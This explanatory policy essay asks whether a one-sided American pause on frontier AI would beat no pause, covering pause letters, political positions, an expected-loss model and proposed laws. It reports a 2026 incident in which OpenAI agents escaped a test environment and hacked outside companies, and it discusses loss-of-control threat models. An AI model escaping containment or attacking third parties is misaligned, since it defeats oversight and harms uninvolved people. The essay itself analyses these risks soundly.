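# Would a one-sided American pause on frontier AI be better or worse than no pause?

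## What is being compared, and how the question arose

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the work of building more capable ones. Most of the companies doing this work are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their closest foreign competitors are Chinese. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, lately, the companies' own staff have argued over whether the work should stop or slow down for a time, because they fear it is advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep the resulting systems safe. One version of the argument is about whether the United States would make the world safer or more dangerous by halting its own frontier development while China and others carried on.

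A pause is a halt to work that makes frontier AI more capable. Existing systems stay in use, and safety research may continue. A pause would usually work by limiting compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers take the amount of computation in a training run as a fair proxy for how powerful the resulting model will be, so a pause could forbid runs above some threshold.

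Pacing means slowing the work without halting it. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), traces the industry's preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism, the belief that somebody will invent the technology sooner or later. On that view, an indefinite pause looks impractical, and the best hope is to slow development enough to get safeguards in place first. People on both sides of the debate use "pause" and "pacing" loosely, but the difference matters because a country that slows a little gives up much less of its lead than one that stops.

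The danger that motivates the question is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop or correct them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical question of whether anyone can monitor and stop a system from the institutional question of whether particular people have the authority, information and time to decide to stop it. A pause could in principle help with both, by giving researchers longer to work on the systems and governments longer to decide who has the authority to stop them.

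### The exact comparison

A unilateral pause binds developers in only one country, here the United States, with no matching promise from others. A mutual pause binds developers in both the United States and China under an agreement. Assessing a unilateral pause means comparing a world where American developers stop and Chinese developers continue with a world where everybody continues.

This comparison is easily confused with others. Hardly anyone disputes that a one-sided pause is worse than a mutual one, so showing this adds little and leaves open whether stopping alone is better than not stopping at all. The opposite mistake is to describe the dangers of an AI race and then credit a one-sided pause with ending the race, even though only the United States would have stopped.

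The question also leaves open when the pause would start and how long it would last. A six-month pause and a five-year pause may well deserve opposite verdicts. "Safer" has to cover harm from every source, because an uncontrollable system built in Shenzhen would also threaten people in Chicago, and on some views a rival government with a decisive lead would too.

### One company and one country

Much of the public argument has been about single companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Martin, July 2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to OpenAI and Anthropic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although each would prefer that both stopped. According to the article, neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, and both are preparing to sell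 shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Individual companies have still paused parts of their work, as OpenAI did with its model training in the summer of 2026.

If one American lab stops, it barely affects the global frontier, because the other American labs carry on with the same pool of researchers and much the same chips. A national law could bind every developer in the country, so that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have to trust the other to stop, but it would not bind China.

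Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer, and that the same is true of countries. The claim seems right for companies, but they extend it to countries too quickly. A single lab is one of several at the frontier, whereas the United States hosts nearly all of them, so an American pause would stop most of the world's frontier work. It would also slow foreign developers if they rely on American work. But a country also has more to lose by falling behind. A company loses revenue and staff, while a state may lose military and political standing that it cannot regain. The argument about companies does not show how large either effect would be.

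### The letter of March 2023 and the debate that followed

The modern debate dates from 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols.

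On paper, the signatories did not ask for a one-sided pause, but in practice their request came closer to one. The institute said it was addressing a very small pool of developers, and the company that had built GPT-4 was American. In its FAQs, the institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months is not long enough, but it gave no estimate to support this. The answer was also awkward because the institute conceded in the same document that the new rules and agencies it hoped for would take longer than six months.

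The six months ran out in September 2023 without a pause. The institute marked the date with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

The same year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised it in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. All the participants thought AI was dangerous and might destroy the world, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would help. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause. Critics said that chips would keep improving during the halt, so progress would resume in one large jump. They also said that if America paused and China did not, America would end the pause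 no further along than when it started, and China would be closer behind.

Some participants preferred what Alexander calls a surgical pause, in which the leading developer continues until just before AI becomes dangerous, then pauses and uses most of its lead for safety work. If China is two years behind, Alexander writes, the right length is 1.9999 years. This is the only proposal in the debate that a leader could in theory carry out alone. It depends on when the danger begins and how long the lead is, and nobody knows either with confidence. Its supporters proposed being very conservative about both.

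David Manheim wanted a pause that would last until a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration was running, with hostile measures such as chip export bans only against countries that refused to cooperate. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which Alexander thought might buy a few decades. Nora Belrose opposed any pause, partly because of what she expected to happen in countries outside it. She predicted that developers would rent training hardware there, the least cautious researchers would join labs there (remotely, if need be), and governments there would invest heavily while they had the chance. As those countries caught up, political pressure would build to lift the pause all at once, which she considered riskier than lifting it gradually. In 2023 there had been no real pause against which to check these forecasts.

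Manheim wrote afterwards that the terms had misled people. Many opponents, he thought, had been arguing against something that supporters were not proposing.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios. A week later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun human understanding and control, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked only that Washington support international work on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

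News reports blurred the difference between preparing to slow AI down and actually doing so. Gold's CNN story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), opened with staff urging Washington to slow AI down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* was more accurate, because the signatories wanted a working way to slow AI down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this separation allowed so many people to sign, since they didn't have to agree on whether it was time to slow down.

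Senior signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta; 267 of the total are anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories are a modest share of their companies' workforces. A tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, with headcounts taken from LinkedIn, puts the share at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. He notes that xAI was conspicuously absent.

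According to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI referred only to a need arising "at some point in the future".

The signatories wrote in their joint statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop alone. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought that an arrangement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The statement's signatories did not say what the United States should do if the international effort failed.

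### What pause advocates formally ask for

Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, presents this confusion as a dialogue. A supporter proposes negotiating a bilateral, enforceable pause with China, and an opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally. The supporter explains the proposal again, offers ways to verify compliance, and asks whether the real worry is Chinese cheating or lost economic benefits, but the opponent gives the same reply each time. The supporter protests that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and cites three advocates. The campaign group PauseAI is "primarily asking for an international pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that the goal is not for one's own country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger describes a sequence of steps that starts with company leaders and ends with the United States and China together.

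Other groups have also proposed treaties. Aaron Scher (2025) set one out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which presented work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty, under which countries would pause once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable.

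PauseAI's own documents are less consistent than the dialogue suggests. *Theory of Change* says that the group expects no single company or country to pause, and concludes that the world needs a treaty. But the October 2024 version of *PauseAI Proposal* calls on individual countries to act "right now", above all the United States, or even California alone. It adds that the pause must become global, because countries cannot be expected to give up their competitive advantage for long if others carry on. So PauseAI did ask for a one-sided first step toward a global pause. Alexander is right about the main demand, but opponents who read PauseAI's material as "unilateral" have a basis in the text. Some advocates do believe that an American pause alone would be better than none, even if they campaign for a treaty.

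### Why the one-sided case still matters

Talks with China may fail. Amodei, in a September 2026 essay that called for pacing, judged the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. If the talks fail, an American government that has come to fear its own AI labs must either pause alone or continue. The comparison also matters for the talks themselves, because a mutual pause that China secretly breaks is in effect a one-sided American pause. The more harm a one-sided pause would do, the more verification American negotiators should insist on.

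Domestic rules may also come first. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Representative Gottheimer (2026) backed the employees' letter and called for mandatory AI rules. A bill for a moratorium on data centres is another domestic route. Any American rule strict enough to halt frontier training would amount to a unilateral pause.

The November 2026 elections made new rules more likely but did not clarify what those rules would be. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Party leaders had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and states may act before Congress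 does.

Federal policy in early December 2026 contained no pause. In August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but officials had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Its accord with the leading companies was nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies are to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. None of these milestones limits how capable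 a model they may train.

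## The house-fire view and the arms-race view

People who disagree about a one-sided American pause usually disagree about where the danger in AI comes from. Some take the house-fire view that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, so the world is safer with fewer and slower builders. Others take the arms-race view that the main danger is a hostile country getting the most powerful systems first, so a country that pauses lets its rival decide the outcome.

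"Arms race" is a common phrase in the debate, but "house fire" is just shorthand. When several houses on a street are burning, putting out any one fire makes the street safer, even if the others go on burning. People who hold the house-fire view usually use other images. David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants development to stop now, describes a runaway train heading for a cliff that nobody can see. In Time in 2023, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because someone else might sprint first, and less carefully.

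These images have different implications for a country acting alone. A train has one set of brakes, so whoever pulls them stops everybody. A person who slows down on the ice takes some of the strain off it but still falls in if somebody else breaks it. The burning street is the only case where each stop is worthwhile by itself, and much of the dispute is about whether AI is like that.

### Danger from the technology

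The house-fire argument assumes that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems far more capable than today's. If so, it matters little whether an American or a Chinese company trains them. Krueger compares the problem to playing chess against a much better player, who will win by moves the weaker player cannot foresee. Grace reported that nearly half of the 550-odd AI researchers she surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, if anyone built high-level machine intelligence. Her survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but not that the chance is the same whichever country builds the technology, which the argument also needs.

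The next premise is that each additional builder adds to the danger, because each could lose control of a system and because competing builders tend to hurry. The argument also depends on the remaining builders not speeding up enough to cancel the benefit of one stopping.

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, thinks a unilateral American pause would also slow foreign developers, because they would no longer have American frontier research to imitate and would need longer to reach the same insights themselves. Her personal opinion is that such a pause would make the world safer than no pause, though an international one would be better. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a similar reason for a domestic slowdown, which is that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from.

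Anyone who compares a pause to putting out one house fire assumes that the other builders won't speed up, since putting out one fire does not make the fire next door burn faster. AI builders elsewhere might speed up if researchers and government money moved to countries outside the pause, as Nora Belrose predicted in 2023. Elmore's point about imitation is a reason to expect the opposite, and its strength depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work.

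Elmore also has a moral reason. She thinks every developer has a duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do. Someone who accepts this duty could favour an American pause even if they expected it to leave the world slightly worse off, just as a person may refuse to take part in a wrong that others will commit anyway. This position is coherent, but it leaves open whether the pause would make the world safer.

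Krueger is as worried about the technology as anyone, but he expects less from one country stopping. He thinks a one-sided pause would buy a few months, or a few years with luck, and then the race would resume. He doubts that researchers would solve the problem in that time, because he thinks they do not even know everything they would need to figure out. An American halt is therefore only an early step in his plan. So someone can hold the house-fire view of the danger and still think that a pause by one country achieves little unless others join it.

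### Danger from the rival

Grace describes an arms race as a trap for countries, much like the prisoner's dilemma for companies. Neither side gains by buying weapons, but a side that stops buying them loses. This applies to AI only if the most capable systems bring decisive military or economic power, China will keep building them whatever America does, and China could overtake an America that stopped. The world would also have to be much worse with China in front. If all this is true, a pause gives up a valuable lead for little in return, because the dangerous technology arrives anyway.

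President Trump summed up the arms-race view on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things he said won't happen. The next day he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

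Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump also argued that winning would itself help address the risks. This claim deserves more attention than the slogan because it could hold even if the risks are real. If the leader gets to choose how carefully to proceed, a careful country has a safety reason to stay ahead. But Trump did not explain how being ahead would make the systems controllable. The government's legal power over a company is also of limited use if the company cannot control what it has built.

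House Speaker Mike Johnson has made the argument at greater length. In March 2026 he told a meeting of lawmakers and business leaders that America would win the AI race if government "resists the siren song of control", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*, and that Congress had a duty to "move at the speed that victory demands". In September he applied the same reasoning to calls for a slowdown, telling CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," in an interview that TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* covers. Two days later he told reporters that losing the edge to China would have "serious national security implications for every American family", as Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported.

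Johnson told CNN that the country has to balance national security against making sure the models are safe, and according to the Associated Press he wants some guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away". But he objects to compulsion by Congress. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, quotes him as wanting to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", and he has said repeatedly that companies are free to slow down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, likewise told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

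This offer is hard to reconcile with the warning about China. If every American company slowed down voluntarily, China would gain on the United States just as much as under an equally strict law. Someone could consistently welcome a voluntary slowdown and oppose a mandatory one if they expected few companies to slow down, or if they objected to government control for other reasons. Johnson seems to have other reasons, since he told CNN that he did not want to "smother American innovation". He didn't say how long a moratorium he had in mind. A halt much shorter than the American lead would not let China overtake, so his conclusion depends on how long that lead is.

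The race argument was popular in Washington well before today's systems existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

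According to the article, companies used this story to win contracts and fend off regulation, and the story may misrepresent what China is trying to do. These motives are a good reason to check the argument's premises, but they do not make the premises false.

Grace objects to the logic of the arms-race argument. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but in this one the winner may be the AI, in which case everyone loses by rushing. This objection is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks, as Trump seems to, that loss of control won't happen. But it does show that the arms-race conclusion depends on beliefs about how dangerous the technology is as well as beliefs about China.

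The two arguments also lead to different conclusions when Chinese officials use them. An official who accepted the house-fire argument would conclude that China should stop, while one who accepted the arms-race argument, with the countries swapped, would conclude that China should hurry.

### Slowing down only as far as the lead allows

Amodei accepts a good deal of both arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, which alarmed him. He writes that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could have caused catastrophic damage, and that one might exist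 within 6 to 12 months. He believes that an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

He asks for pacing rather than a pause, so that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step is the closest to one-sided American action, because it would slow American companies without binding anyone in China.

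In a passage quoted and summarised in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which he says would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects those projects to run the safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if the projects avoided disaster, he thinks they would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

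The first reason is about the technology and the second is about who is ahead, so someone could accept one and reject the other. The claim that American companies are more careful also fits poorly with the rest of the essay. Amodei's main example of dangerous AI behaviour comes from an American company, and he says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own firm. Chinese developers might still be less careful, but he would need evidence about them to show it.

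If the American lead determines how long the United States can slow down, it makes sense to widen the lead. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote use of data centres, and prevent the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years. Others think the United States already has more time than it seems. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which a few months' delay would not remove. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people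 believe.

Amodei has since moved towards legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's follow-up proposes five principles for an AI law, including mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress enacted such a limit before other countries did, the United States would be slowing down alone.

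Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead in benchmark scores, factory robots, cyber defence or the everyday use of AI without leading in all of them. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI systems may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treating the same systems as obedient tools of the Chinese state when he writes about China.

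That criticism is fair against anyone who counts both dangers in full. But it doesn't rule out worrying about both, since nobody knows whether advanced systems will be controllable. Someone can consistently think that they may escape control and that, if they don't, it will matter a great deal who owns them.

Chinese commentators have noticed how much Amodei and the White House have in common. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who say that both American camps want to contain China and preserve American dominance. This is partly right about Amodei, because he bases how much caution is acceptable on the size of the American lead. It does not fit Elmore or Krueger, who would stop before the lead was large enough to allow it.

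### A rule for weighing the two dangers

A short calculation makes it easier to see where these people part company. The rule is original to this comparison and comes from no published model. It uses three quantities:

- R is the catastrophe probability, the chance that AI development anywhere ends in loss of control or a comparable disaster.
- q is the chance that the rival ends up ahead, if there is no catastrophe.
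- v is the harm of the rival ending up ahead, as a share of the harm of a catastrophe. If v is 0.1, ten such outcomes would be as bad as one catastrophe.

A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1. With probability R the loss is 1, and with probability 1 − R there is no catastrophe and the average loss is q times v. The expected loss is therefore

R + (1 − R)qv

The factor (1 − R) deals with Bauschard's contradiction. Who is ahead matters only in cases where people keep control, so the rule never counts both harms in full.

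Let 0 stand for the world without a pause and 1 for the world with one. The pause is better when it has the lower expected loss, which after rearranging means

R₀ − R₁ > v[(1 − R₁)q₁ − (1 − R₀)q₀]

The left side is how much the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe, and the right side is the extra harm from the rival getting ahead.

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of ending up ahead without a pause and a 50% chance with one, so q₀ = 0.1 and q₁ = 0.5. A person with the house-fire view might think a pause lowers R from 0.50 to 0.35 and that second place is fairly bad, with v = 0.1. The left side is then 0.15, and the right side is 0.1 × (0.65 × 0.5 − 0.50 × 0.1) = 0.0275. On these numbers the pause is clearly better, even though it makes the rival five times as likely to end up ahead.

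A person with the arms-race view might think that a pause lowers R only from 0.05 to 0.04, and that second place is worse, with v = 0.3. The left side is then 0.01 and the right side is 0.3 × (0.96 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.1), or 0.1155, so the pause is much worse than no pause. Both people use the same formula and the same guesses about how much a pause would help the rival, so they disagree only about R and v.

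In these examples R matters more than v. If the two people swapped only their values of v, neither would change their mind. With the house-fire figures, a pause is better than no pause until v reaches about 0.55, where second place is more than half as bad as a catastrophe. With the arms-race figures, a pause is worse unless v is below about 0.03. So someone could agree with Johnson that Chinese dominance would be terrible and still favour a pause, provided they also believed that a pause would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

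A pause has to lower the risk a lot to be worthwhile, and a high starting risk is not enough. Suppose R is 0.50 without a pause and 0.45 with one, because China builds much the same systems anyway. With v = 0.3, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.0675, so the pause is worse than no pause. A person can therefore think AI is as likely as not to end in disaster and still oppose stopping alone.

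The pause can also raise R. If the American companies are the more careful ones and their absence lets a less careful builder finish first, the risk might rise from 0.20 to 0.25. The left side of the rule is then −0.05, and the right side, with v = 0.1, is 0.0295, so the pause is worse both for risk and for who is ahead. It would be worse even if v were zero, meaning that nobody cared who was ahead. Amodei describes this situation when he says that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are preventing. It is the most serious challenge to the house-fire view because it uses that view's own standard. Answering it requires arguing that Chinese developers are about as careful as American ones, or that the extra time is worth more than the difference in care.

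Amodei's ceiling also makes sense under the rule. If a slowdown is short enough to leave the rival's chances unchanged, q₁ equals q₀ and the right side shrinks to v × q₀ × (R₀ − R₁), which is smaller than the left side whenever R falls at all. Even a person with the arms-race figures should accept such a slowdown. If it raises q from 0.10 to 0.12 and still lowers R from 0.05 to 0.04, the right side is about 0.006 and the left side is 0.01, so slowing down is still better. But a short slowdown probably improves safety less than a long one, and Amodei's case depends on the extra time lowering R enough. If R falls only to 0.045, the left side is 0.005 and slowing down is slightly worse.

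| Invented case | R without → with | q without → with | v | Expected loss without → with | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | 0.50 → 0.35 | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.505 → 0.383 | Pause |
| Arms race | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.079 → 0.184 | No pause |
| High risk, little reduction | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.515 → 0.533 | No pause |
| Less careful rival | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.208 → 0.288 | No pause |
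| Slowdown within the lead | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.079 → 0.075 | Slow down |

The rule leaves out Elmore's duty not to build and the benefits that a pause would delay, such as the medical advances Amodei hopes for. It also treats "ahead" as a yes-or-no matter, although a rival that is slightly ahead in one field may pose no great threat. The value of v depends on who is judging, since a Chinese official would not regard Chinese leadership in AI as a harm.

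The inputs are also linked. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American work, an American pause slows them too, which keeps q₁ down and may also lower R₁. If they respond by racing harder, both could go up.

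## What the United States would stop, and what could move abroad

How much a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe depends on what American developers would have to stop doing. People use "pause" to mean at least five different rules, some of which would allow most frontier work to continue.

| Rule | What it forbids | Who would enforce it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Training above a set amount of computation | A federal regulator | Existing models and small training runs |
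| Cap on research compute | Spending more than a small share of a company's compute on new capabilities | Auditors with access to company systems | Services for customers, safety research, a little capability research |
| Limit on automated research | Using the newest models to do AI research | Auditors who can see what the models are doing | Training, and research by people and older models |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building or upgrading AI data centres | The Department of Energy, in the Senate bill | Existing data centres and all the training done there |
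| Longer holding of finished models | Releasing a model before a review ends | A federal reviewer | Training, and use of the model inside the company |

### Stopping training, research or release

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the bill that comes closest to banning large training runs. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. According to a hostile commentary, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above a threshold of 10^25 computing operations (fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts a finished model). Such a rule would also stop some safety work,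 because developers often retrain a model to remove a dangerous behaviour.

The AI Futures Project has a simpler way to get much the same result. The government would require each company to use all its compute for external inference, which means running finished models for customers. Any chips left over would sit idle. The company would keep earning money but would have no compute left to train a new model. It could still generate training data and store it for later, and its engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. Safety research that needs many chips would also stop, unless the regulator made an exception for it and could distinguish it from capability research.

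The project's cap on research compute is meant to avoid that last problem. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would therefore pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. In a one-sided pause, those competitors include Chinese companies. The project limits publication to safety work partly for this reason, but it still assumes that the published work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

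A limit on automated research would directly target recursive self-improvement. Companies could still train new models of any size, but they would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after training a model before using it for AI research. The rule would have little effect on companies if AI contributes little to research, and it would slow them most if AI began to speed research up dramatically. People who doubt that a fast takeoff is coming therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

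In the long run, the project would prefer to limit risk directly rather than limit compute. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential disaster, and the government might forbid any risk above 1% a month. A company with strong evidence of safety could carry on. But the assessors would rely on judgement, and a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. Rules about compute are cruder but harder to abuse.

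Holding finished models back for longer would be the mildest of the five rules. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. A compulsory version could delay releases by months, which would also keep foreign companies from learning from the newest models' outputs in the meantime. But the developer could still use the model internally, even to build the next one. If the main danger is AI improving AI inside companies, this rule would not prevent it and would let the public see less of it.

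In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed 23 measures to prepare for pacing, none of which would stop anything yet. Under its definition of pacing, the government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to useful applications. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The preparatory measures include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, incident reports, whistleblower protections, and a demonstration data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify.

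The institute also wants any early policy to avoid putting more cautious countries at a disadvantage. A one-sided pause would, almost by definition, disadvantage the country that paused.

### The data-centre bill

Sanders's other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt data center construction. He introduced it on 25 March. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building such a site, or upgrade one. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine co-sponsors, and Heffernan counted 20 by November.

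The freeze would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal officials to approve AI products before release and ensuring that workers share in the gains. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and that they create union jobs and win the consent of the communities around them. One of the laws would have to expressly end the freeze. In the meantime, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but the bill contains no penalties for breaking the freeze.

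Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". It is closer to pacing. Developers could go on training larger models in the data centres they already have, and could take chips away from customers to do it. The effect would grow with time, since companies could not add capacity and probably could not swap old chips for new ones. (The bill does not define "upgrading", but it counts server racks as part of a data centre.)

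So the freeze would have the least effect at first, which is a serious weakness if dangerous systems are only a year or so away. The Institute for Progress objects that the freeze would also deny new compute to people using AI for other purposes. Two of the institute's 23 measures, on electricity and construction, would make data centres easier to build.

### Who could order a pause

Congress has passed no law for halting AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could still make companies slow down today with essentially no preparation. This may be true in practice, but the project does not say which law would allow it. It acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might a new agency with the power to compel audits. It mentions only one statute, the Defense Production Act, as a possible way to control the supply of compute. Congress passed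 that law in 1950 to let presidents get the goods they needed for national defence, so using it to stop companies from making something would stretch its purpose.

The Supreme Court has rejected similar stretches of legal authority before. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance. A halt to frontier AI would very probably count as such a matter. Companies could also ask a judge to suspend the order during the case, which might be enough to defeat a six-month pause.

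A new statute would remove most of these difficulties. Companies might still demand compensation for their losses, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A data-centre freeze looks fairly similar, but an order to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle is less so, and it is harder to predict how a court would rule on it.

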